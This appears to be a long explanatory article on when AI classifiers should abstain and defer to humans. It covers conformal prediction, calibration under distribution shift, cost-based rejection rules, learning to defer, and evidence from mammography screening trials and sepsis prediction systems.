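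2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the cut-off. Its position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration patients and α is the error allowance. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, return every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

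If the model gives a new patient 92% for pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia. If it gives 48% for pneumonia, 37% for heart failure, 10% for collapsed lung and 5% for normal, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. A hospital could treat every set with more than one diagnosis as an abstention, and the doctor would still see which diagnoses remained.

The guarantee holds because the new patient's correct diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (lowest) to 100th among all 100 scores. If it ranks in the first 90, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the correct diagnosis. The probability of this is therefore 90% if no scores are tied. With a different number of calibration patients, n, rounding can raise the probability by at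 most 1/(n + 1).

This argument holds however good or bad the model is. If the model's probabilities were random, the sets would still contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but only because they would list nearly every diagnosis for nearly every patient.

Researchers call the 90% figure the "coverage" of the sets, meaning the share of sets that contain the right answer. This is different from the share of cases on which a system gives a judgement.

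### What the conformal guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the sets always contain the right answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one, they still meet the 90% guarantee. In a hospital where one patient in ten is a child, the method could meet the guarantee even if its sets missed the right answer for every child.

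No method can guarantee 90% for each individual patient without further assumptions. A hospital can get the guarantee for particular groups, such as adults and children, by calculating a separate cut-off for each. It needs enough calibration patients in every group and has to know in advance which groups matter.

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets with a single answer, which a hospital would be most likely to act on. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis, which is wrong for 80 of them, and the other 500 get larger sets, which miss the right diagnosis for 20. The overall error rate is 100/1,000, the 10% that the developer allowed. But if the hospital abstains on the larger sets, its selective risk is 80/500, or 16%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking the error rate separately for sets of different sizes, which would reveal this problem.

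The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 calibration patients, the true rate for a particular hospital varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. An unlucky draw could leave the hospital with a rate of 85% for as long as it uses that cut-off. With 1,000 calibration patients, the rate is typically between 88% and 92%.

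Finally, the rank argument fails if new patients do not resemble the calibration patients. Suppose the hospital buys a different scanner, and the model now gives the correct diagnosis a probability below 15% for a quarter of patients. The sets then contain the correct diagnosis only 75% of the time. They may not get larger, because the model can give a high probability to a wrong diagnosis, so doctors might notice the change only after confirming enough diagnoses by other means. One system for predicting sepsis uses conformal prediction to detect unfamiliar patients rather than to guarantee its answers. Other versions of conformal prediction give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, which requires some knowledge of how the caseload has changed.

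### The Air Force experiment

A US Air Force test suggests that an AI system's confidence can be badly wrong when conditions change. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental target recognition program that performed well under ideal conditions. The testers first gave it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent" of the time but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

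If the program's average confidence was 90%, its expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 65 percentage points, about four times that of the overconfident CIFAR-100 network. Abstaining below 80% confidence would probably have let most of the errors through. Temperature scaling on images from the first sensor would not have helped much either, since the program did well on those images.

The figures are rough. They come from Simpson's spoken remarks in 2021, and Defense One cites no test report, so it is unclear how many images the testers used or how they measured confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from this account which change made the program perform worse. Simpson was describing a test, although Air Force Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions".

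Simpson blamed the training data. This problem is harder to fix for missiles than for driverless cars, because developers can photograph pedestrians from every angle but have few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles. Some developers therefore generate artificial training images.

### Which methods hold up under distribution shift?

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several methods on data increasingly unlike the training data. They altered ImageNet photographs in 80 ways, using 16 types of distortion, such as blurring, at five strengths each. In a separate test, they replaced some of the category values in records of online advertisements at random. The table gives the ECE in percentage points across the altered versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

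| Method | Photographs, median | Photographs, upper quartile | Advertisements, median | Advertisements, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

Ensembles were much better calibrated than the other two methods on the distorted photographs. On the advertisements, ensembles were no better calibrated than a single network, and temperature scaling made calibration worse. In most of the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, calibration worsened with every method as the shift grew.

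Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from genetic sequences, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 classes they had not been trained on. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

Artificial distortions may be a poor guide to the changes a hospital encounters. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight image tasks with more realistic shifts. These included mammograms from a different scanner, chest X-rays from a different population, and tissue slides stained by a different procedure. Ensembles were again better calibrated than single models.

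The researchers also adapted *foundation models*, which other developers had already trained on very large image collections, to each task. These models were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. A test of different model sizes suggested that the earlier training was responsible, not the size of the model. The best results overall came from ensembles of adapted foundation models, with temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging.

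For a single model, a simple change to temperature scaling improved calibration under shift, even for medical images. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-out images used to choose T. They added about one photograph for every ten original images. This worked at least as well as a newer method designed for shift. The photographs may help by raising T, which reduces confidence on everything.

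The improvement often came with worse calibration on familiar images, so a hospital that rarely changes its equipment might reasonably prefer ordinary temperature scaling. The texture photographs also often made ensembles worse, so using them is not a safe default for every system.

### Why a calibrated score can be useless for abstention

Suppose 20% of the patients who have a chest X-ray at a hospital have pneumonia, and a model ignores the images and gives every patient this base rate. It always answers "no pneumonia" with 80% confidence and is right for 80% of patients, so its ECE is zero. But its confidence is the same for every patient, so it can't be used to identify those the model is more likely to get wrong. A confidence threshold of 80% or lower makes the model judge every patient, with a selective risk of 20%, and any higher threshold makes it abstain on all of them. Ovadia and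 colleagues describe such predictions as perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

The *Brier score* does penalise this model. For a system with two labels, it can be calculated as the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The base-rate model scores 0.16. A perfectly calibrated system that reports 95% confidence for 600 patients, 80% for 250 and 60% for 150 scores about 0.10, because it separates easier cases from harder ones.

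A badly calibrated score can still be useful for abstention, because abstention depends on how the score ranks cases. A system that reports 55% confidence whenever it is right and 51% whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, but abstaining below 53% would remove all its errors.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure this by comparing a system with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but accepts all its right answers before any wrong ones. The overconfident X-ray system was right for 787 of 1,000 patients. With a perfect ranking, its top 600 answers would all have been right. It was right for 88% of the 600 patients it was most confident about, so the gap at 60% coverage is 12 percentage points. Some of that gap may be noise in the cases themselves that no score could remove, such as the faint shadow that only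 sometimes means pneumonia.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the 12-point gap, because with two labels it never changes the order of the patients by confidence. With more labels it can reorder a few cases, but the effect is small. When Rabanser and Papernot tested three types of network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration in all three but barely changed the gap. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging can reorder cases.

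Some calibration methods worsen the ranking of cases by confidence. Histogram binning replaces every score within a range with a single value, so a system that must abstain on half the cases in that range can only choose them at random.

To check whether a model's confidence score could rank its answers better, a developer can train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them more accurately than the score does, the score is missing information that could improve abstention.

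Confidence scores that rank familiar cases well may rank cases from a new hospital less well. Rabanser and Papernot trained a cancer detection model on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested it on slides from another. The gap between the model's ranking and a perfect one grew, so abstaining on the least confident cases removed fewer of the errors than a perfect ranking would have.

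## When should a system decline a case, and who takes it then?

Even when a system ranks cases well by confidence, someone has to choose the threshold below which it declines. The best choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than passing the case on, and on how often the person who takes the case is right.

### Chow's rule

Under Chow's rejection rule, a system should answer or decline depending on which has the lower expected loss. Suppose the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining. If the system's most likely label has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should answer when 1 − p < c, or equivalently when p > 1 − c. If c is 0.2, meaning that one error is as bad as five reviews, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. With two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least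 50%, so the system should never decline if c is more than 0.5.

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. But small errors often do no harm because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. At a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. The overconfident X-ray system reported 95% confidence for patients it judged correctly 88% of the time. With a threshold of 75%, it was right to answer for them. It also reported 80% for patients it judged correctly only 70% of the time, so it should have declined those cases.

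### A missed case that costs 20

In medicine, the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia costs 20, a false alarm costs 1, and a radiologist's review costs 0.3. If p is now the probability of pneumonia, the system has three options:

- Answering "no pneumonia" is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is 20p.
- Answering "pneumonia" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p.
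- Declining costs 0.3.

If p is the probability of pneumonia, the expected loss is 20p for answering "no pneumonia", 1 − p for answering "pneumonia", and 0.3 for declining. The system should decline when both 20p and 1 − p are more than 0.3, which is when the probability of pneumonia is between 1.5% and 70%. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) derives the general formulas.

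| Probability of pneumonia | Cost of "no pneumonia" | Cost of "pneumonia" | Cost of review | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.30 | "No pneumonia" |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Review |
| 40% | 8.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Review |
| 80% | 16.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | "Pneumonia" |

The system should decline a case when it is 97% confident that the patient does not have pneumonia, but answer when it is 75% confident that the patient does. A single confidence threshold can't produce this behavior.

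If nobody were available to review cases, the system should switch from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia" when 20p equals 1 − p, which happens at a probability of 1/21, or about 4.8%. At that probability, either answer has an expected loss of 20/21, or about 0.95. No patient has a higher expected loss than this if the system gives the answer with the lower expected loss, so a review is never worthwhile if the review itself counts as a loss of more than 0.95.

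The cost of review is often the hardest to estimate. Hu notes that the costs of errors may be known from the application, while the costs of rejection generally are not. Yet the cost of review strongly affects which cases the system should decline. If a review costs 0.1, the system should decline cases with a probability between 0.5% and 90%, and if a review costs 0.6, between 3% and 40%. A hospital may find it easier to say how many X-rays its radiologists can read in a day than what a review costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes Pietraszek's method for finding the thresholds that minimize the total cost of errors within such a limit.

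### When the reviewer makes mistakes too

Setting a fixed cost of 0.3 for each review assumes that the reviewer is equally reliable for every patient. Suppose instead that the radiologist misses 10% of pneumonia cases and wrongly diagnoses pneumonia in 5% of other patients, whatever the system's score. The expected cost of a review is then 0.3 + 20 × 0.1 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p), or 0.35 + 1.95p. The system should now decline only when p is between about 1.9% and 22%. Above 22%, the risk of a miss by the radiologist makes the expected cost of a review higher than that of treating the patient for pneumonia straight away.

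*Learning to defer* is a group of methods that take the human's errors into account. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the name and gave an example from skin cancer. A model has learned that it is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, so it declines any case that might be one. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. It should defer more often on illnesses the doctor knows well. If the doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients and the model's are less so, the model should defer less often for that group.

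Madras and colleagues train the model to minimise the whole system's loss, which is the model's loss on the cases it answers plus the human's loss on the cases it defers. They prove that this reduces to ordinary rejection when the human's loss is the same for every case. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also allows a penalty for consulting the expert, similar to the 0.3 above.

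Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if all errors are equally bad and consulting the human has no drawbacks, the system should defer when the human is at least as likely to be right as the model. If the X-ray system is 60% confident about a faint shadow and radiologists are right about such shadows 55% of the time, it should answer. It should defer on an infant's X-ray, even at 90% confidence, if the hospital's paediatric radiologist is right 97% of the time. The radiologist may also know things the model does not, such as how the patient looked in the examination room.

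To apply this rule, developers need records of what the human decided on past cases and whether those decisions were right. They could then train one model to make the diagnosis and another to predict when the human will be right, and compare the two confidence scores. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the diagnostic model is too simple to fit every kind of case. In their example, the expert always classifies the larger of two groups correctly. A simple model trained to fit both groups does badly on each. If the model were trained to diagnose and defer at the same time, it could leave the larger group to the expert and fit only the smaller one.

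One method trains a model to decide when to defer by treating "defer" as an extra label. When the human was wrong about a training case, the model is rewarded only for giving the right answer. When the human was right, it is also rewarded for deferring. But a model trained to leave some patients to a particular radiologist may be bad at judging those patients when the radiologist is away.

CoDoC, a system that Google researchers published in 2023, works with an existing diagnostic model without retraining it, which makes it easier to add to a commercial product whose inner workings the hospital can't change. It uses past cases to learn the score ranges in which the doctor's opinion is more reliable than the model's. But if its only input is the score, it can't distinguish two patients with the same score when one of them would be much harder for the doctor to diagnose.

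Much of the early evidence for learning to defer comes from simulated experts. Madras and colleagues had difficulty obtaining real decisions, so they simulated three decision-makers: one accurate, one biased and one inconsistent. Deferral improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined system. Mozannar and Sontag used some real human labels for photographs, but their chest X-ray experts were simulated. Real radiologists may change their behaviour when they receive only the cases a system has declined.

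Other papers consider more complicated staffing, with several experts (*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, 2026) or experts who vary (*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, 2026). *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on controlling how the workload is distributed. Without such control, the most accurate radiologist would receive most of the difficult cases.

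### When does a higher threshold improve accuracy?

Raising a confidence threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate, but not always. Suppose a system judges 300 patients, 100 at each of three levels of confidence. It is right for 80 of the high-confidence patients, 90 of the medium and 60 of the low. If it answers for everyone, its accuracy is 230/300, or 77%. If it declines the low-confidence patients, accuracy rises to 170/200, or 85%. If it also declines the medium-confidence patients, accuracy falls to 80%.

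Doku calls the exact condition for avoiding this the Confidence Gate Theorem. Accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, the cases removed at each step are on average no more accurate than the cases that remain. The proof uses a weighted average. Let A₁ be the accuracy above the lower threshold, A₂ the accuracy above the higher one, and B the accuracy of the cases in between. If w is the share of the original answers that remain, then

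A₁ = w × A₂ + (1 − w) × B

A₁ is the average of B and A₂. If B is no greater than A₂, then neither is A₁, so raising the threshold has kept accuracy the same or increased it. If B is greater than A₂, then so is A₁, and raising the threshold has reduced accuracy. A developer can check for this by sorting test cases into confidence bands and looking for a band where the system is more accurate than it is on the cases above that band.

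Doku calls the theorem straightforward and is more interested in when the condition holds. One test used records of 10,000 hospital stays and a model that assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose at every step as coverage fell, from 35% when the model answered every case to 86% at 8% coverage and 98.6% at 0.9%. The condition held, but a hospital that wanted 98.6% accuracy would get an answer for only about 90 of the 10,000 stays.

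A dataset of film ratings provides the clearest contrast. A model predicted how many stars a person would give a film, and its confidence depended on how many ratings it had for that person or film. Doku tested it on people who were new to the system, so confidence came from the number of ratings each film had. Removing the least confident quarter of predictions in steps of 5% reduced the typical error at each step, from 1.057 stars to 1.012. Films with few ratings are harder to predict, so the count identified the worst predictions.

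When Doku instead trained the model on older ratings and tested it on newer ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 with the first 10% of predictions removed, then rose to 1.035 with a quarter removed. The number of ratings shows how much evidence the system has of a person's past taste, but not whether that taste has changed. Someone with hundreds of old ratings therefore gets a high confidence score even if the predictions no longer fit. A hospital could have the same problem with a patient whose long record predates a major operation.

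Resetting the threshold on recent data did not help. When Doku reset it for successive blocks of 5,000 ratings, the average error with 15% of predictions removed was 1.032, compared with 1.028 when the threshold stayed fixed. The confidence score had ranked the cases in the wrong order, and moving the threshold does not change the ranking. Measuring uncertainty by the disagreement among five models worked better. The error fell from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small rise along the way.

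These differences are small, and the evidence about change over time comes from one set of film ratings. The explanation is still plausible for other systems, because a count of past observations doesn't reflect what has changed since.

### Breast screening in Germany

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence about deferral in practice. In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests.

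Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated an AI system that classified only the examinations for which it had high confidence. It classed examinations scoring below a lower threshold as normal and those scoring above an upper threshold as suspicious. For the rest, the radiologist's original decision stood. The table shows results from two screening sites whose images the developers had not used in training. The three versions that combine AI and radiologist decisions differ in how many cancers the developers allowed the system to class as normal when they set the lower threshold on earlier data.

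| Who decides | Examinations correctly classed as normal by AI | Cancers detected | Cancer-free examinations correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Both, 5% of cancers allowed | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| Both, 3% of cancers allowed | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Both, 1% of cancers allowed | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

The AI performed worse than a radiologist when it classified every examination, but having it refer uncertain cases to a radiologist detected more cancers than either did alone. Referring more cases increased both the number of cancers detected and the number of false alarms. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept all of the AI's confident classifications. It also included only cancers found by screening, so those missed by both original radiologists were left out. Vara, which makes the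 system, funded the work.

Twelve German screening sites used a later version of the system between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of this use that covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Three of the paper's authors work for Vara.

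The system tagged examinations it rated very unlikely to show cancer as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before they opened the images. If it rated an examination highly suspicious, the radiologist first read the images without help. If the radiologist found nothing, the software displayed a "safety net" warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The other examinations had no label, and the radiologist read them as usual. Deferral needed no new reviewer because two radiologists were already reading every examination.

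The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist had used the system. The system labeled 59.4% of their examinations normal and 1.5% highly suspicious, leaving about 39% unlabeled.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, with 1.4 cases per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group. Some of these cancers would never have caused harm, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. Radiologists found 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 4.8 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

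The safety net accounts for many of the additional cancers detected. The system classed 3,959 examinations in the AI group as suspicious enough for a warning, and showed the warning for the 2,233 that a radiologist had called unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose warnings radiologists did not accept also had cancer.

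The higher detection rate is therefore mainly evidence that the warnings helped. PRAIM did not include a version of the system that labelled every examination, so it can't show how much leaving 39% unlabelled helped. The simulation by Leibig and colleagues is better evidence on that point, since it compared the same AI with and without referral.

### Cancers among the "normal" examinations

Radiologists in the AI group sent 8,032 examinations to a consensus conference even though the system had tagged them as normal. This led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every six among the other examinations.

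The 20 cancers include only those that a radiologist noticed despite the tag. In the control group, read without the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the system had classed as normal. That is 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. The tag may have led some radiologists to look less carefully. But the numbers are small, and radiologists may have avoided the AI viewer for examinations that worried them. Follow-up over two to three years should show how many cancers appeared between screenings, including any that everyone missed.

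Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on unlabelled ones and 99 seconds on those in the safety net. The study could measure reading times only in the AI group, and normal examinations may be quicker to read anyway, so it is unclear how much time the tag saved.

The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI group therefore contained a higher share of examinations that the system considered normal, 59.4% compared with 53.3% in the control group. Radiologists switched because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for much of the study, and because its annotations were awkward to show at a consensus conference with colleagues who used other software.

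Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They estimated each examination's chance of being in the AI group, based on which radiologists read it and whether the system had tagged it as normal, and gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have been in either group. Without this adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the other group, and the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the other. The finding that recalls did not increase therefore depends entirely on the adjustment.

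Several alternative analyses gave similar results. A test that looked for a difference where there should be none found a difference of only 0.8%, although the uncertainty ranged from −9.9% to 11.6%. This is reassuring, but radiologists may also have chosen their software for reasons the study did not record.

### Leaving low-risk examinations unread in Córdoba

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further and removed low-risk examinations from human reading. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes them in detail. A commercial system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI strategy, examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

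The trial avoided PRAIM's self-selection problem by applying both strategies to all 31,301 women. Two radiologists also read every examination without AI, so the trial could count cancers that the AI strategy would have missed.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
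| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found more cancers with 63.6% fewer readings, but it also led to a 14.8% relative increase in recalls, when the researchers had planned to accept at most 5%. OncoDaily correctly reported that recalls missed this target, although Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reported that they had met it.

The two strategies together found 252 cancers, of which standard reading missed 54 and the AI strategy missed 24. The system had scored 11 of those 24 as low risk, so no radiologist would have seen them. In *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, compares these 11 with the 54 missed without AI. Comparing 24 with 54 is fairer and still favours the AI strategy. Neither figure includes cancers that both strategies missed.

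Radiologists could have used the AI's help on the high-scoring examinations, which produced the extra detections, and still read the low-scoring ones. Leaving those unread saved 39,834 readings and missed 11 cancers, or about 3,600 readings saved for each cancer missed. Standard reading took 316 readings for each cancer it found. At 39 seconds each, the average for "normal" examinations in PRAIM, 3,600 readings would take about 39 hours. A programme with enough radiologists might well decide that finding one more cancer is worth that time, but one with a long waiting list could probably find more cancers by using the time to screen more women.

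Moving the threshold changes how many examinations go unread for each cancer missed. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* calculated the effect for 99,489 past examinations in Norway. Leaving examinations with scores of 1 to 5 unread would have removed 55,150 examinations and missed 15 of the 688 cancers that screening had found, or about 3,700 examinations per missed cancer. Also leaving those with scores of 6 and 7 unread would have removed another 15,297 examinations and missed another 6 cancers, or about 2,500 examinations per additional missed cancer.

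A programme can also give low-risk examinations to one radiologist instead of two. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard double reading or to a strategy in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each examination. The AI strategy reduced the reading workload by 44% (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026). The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was 12% lower in the AI group (Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, 2026). PRAIM and AITIC have not reported this rate, which is the most direct check on whether the low-risk label is safe.

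Leaving examinations unread also removes a person who might notice a problem with the images. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, call for automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before any programme adopts their strategy. ScreenPoint Medical states that using Transpara this way is outside its current approvals in the United States and Europe. Thresholds may also need to change between sites. When Google tried its mammography system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the images differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

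## How can a system detect data it should not judge?

Bad data can lead a system to give a wrong answer with high confidence, so developers add separate checks on the input. A check may look for missing or impossible values, measure image quality, or test whether the case resembles the training data. These checks matter most when no person looks at the data, as with the low-risk mammograms under the AI strategy in Córdoba.

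### Missing, old and impossible values

The simplest check sets a lowest and a highest plausible value for each measurement. If a nurse types a heart rate of 720 instead of 72, the system can refuse the value and ask for another. The limits have to be wide because very ill patients have extreme readings, so the check misses an error such as 92 for 72.

Missing values are harder to notice because software often fills them in. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. When a patient has no new result for a blood test, COMPOSER reuses the last one, or uses an average if there is no earlier result. An untested patient therefore looks like the average patient, who does not have sepsis.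 Shashikumar and colleagues warn that such a patient may get a low score that gives staff false confidence.

A minimum-data rule can stop a system from making predictions with almost no data. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of COMPOSER that makes a prediction only if the patient has at least one vital sign and one laboratory result from the past 24 hours. The rule is easy for staff to understand, but one temperature reading and one blood count are enough to satisfy it.

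Hospitals can also check input data across all their patients. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar et al., 2024) describes a dashboard that tracks the median of every input and compares it with limits taken from the training data. If a laboratory started reporting glucose in different units, the median glucose value would change sharply. The dashboard would not catch a wrong value for a single patient, because one value barely affects the median.

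### How COMPOSER compares a new patient with old ones

COMPOSER is designed to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors would suspect it, and it updates its prediction every hour. It uses 40 variables, including 34 vital signs and laboratory results; the rest are details such as age and length of stay. It has three modules.

The first module reduces the influence of old measurements. It expresses each measurement as a distance from the average, in standard deviations, and multiplies it by a weight that falls with time:

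weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × hours / 24)))

The model learns a separate α for each variable, because some measurements go out of date faster than others. If α is 1, the weight is 1 for a new measurement, 0.54 after one day and 0.24 after two. A lactate level two standard deviations above average therefore counts as 1.08 instead of 2 after a day. A small neural network then condenses all the weighted values into a list of 40 numbers, called a representation.

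The second module decides whether the patient is familiar enough to judge. It holds two sets of representations from the training hospital, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. The developers left out examples with too much missing data or too large a prediction error. They set these limits using a measure that penalises missed sepsis more than false alarms. The comparison has three steps:

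1. Add up the cosine similarities between the new patient and every example in the septic set. This is the same measure of similarity that a face recognition system can use.
2. Do the same for each stored example, and calculate the share of them that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
3. Repeat both steps with the non-septic set. If the share is above 5% for either set, the patient goes to the third module. Otherwise the output is "indeterminate".

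Suppose each set holds 1,000 examples. If 20 septic and 30 non-septic examples are at least as unusual as the new patient, the shares are 2% and 3%, and the case is indeterminate. If instead 200 non-septic examples are at least as unusual, that share is 20% and the patient passes. A patient who passes may still have sepsis, and the third module, another neural network, calculates that risk.

The system takes its ranking step from conformal prediction but uses it only to decide whether to answer, so the step does not guarantee how often the sepsis predictions will be right.

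The comparison can also miss unusual data. Cosine similarity ignores the overall scale of the numbers in a representation, so one with every number ten times too large would score the same as a normal one. The network that condenses the data may also discard whatever made the patient unusual, so range checks are still useful.

### Which hours does COMPOSER decline?

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on intensive care and emergency patients at the hospital that supplied its training data, on later patients there, and on patients at an outside hospital. The table gives the range across these three groups. Each case is one hour of a patient's stay.

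| | Non-septic hours classed as indeterminate | Septic hours classed as indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

The lower rate for septic hours is partly a design choice, because separate sets let the developers control the two rates independently. The rates differed by only a few percentage points between hospitals, so missing data may explain more of the abstentions than unfamiliar patients do.

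When an hour is indeterminate, COMPOSER tries again an hour later. New results may have arrived by then, so the patient may still get a prediction. In the median group, COMPOSER rejected all the septic hours of only 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

At the outside hospital, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network using the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that means about one false alarm an hour instead of six. The reduction was 85% in intensive care and 78% in the emergency department.

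The 85% fall in false alarms cannot be credited to abstention alone, because the ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. COMPOSER still detected 79% of septic hours in the outside hospital's intensive care units, so removing 85% of the false alarms should have greatly increased the share of alarms that were correct, but that share was 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network. The two measures may count repeated alarms differently.

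### When a new hospital produces more abstentions

A second sepsis model reacted more strongly to a change of hospital. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts whether intensive care patients with sepsis will die in hospital. It can return "survival", "nonsurvival", both or neither. It returns both when it cannot distinguish the outcomes. Returning neither, the empty set, typically means that the patient differs from the training data.

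The system flagged 29.4% of patients for a clinician to review at the hospital that supplied the training data, and 38.6% on data from many other hospitals. A check should flag more patients when they are unfamiliar, but the increase did not fully compensate for the change. The error rate among the patients it did not flag still rose from about 15% to about 19%.

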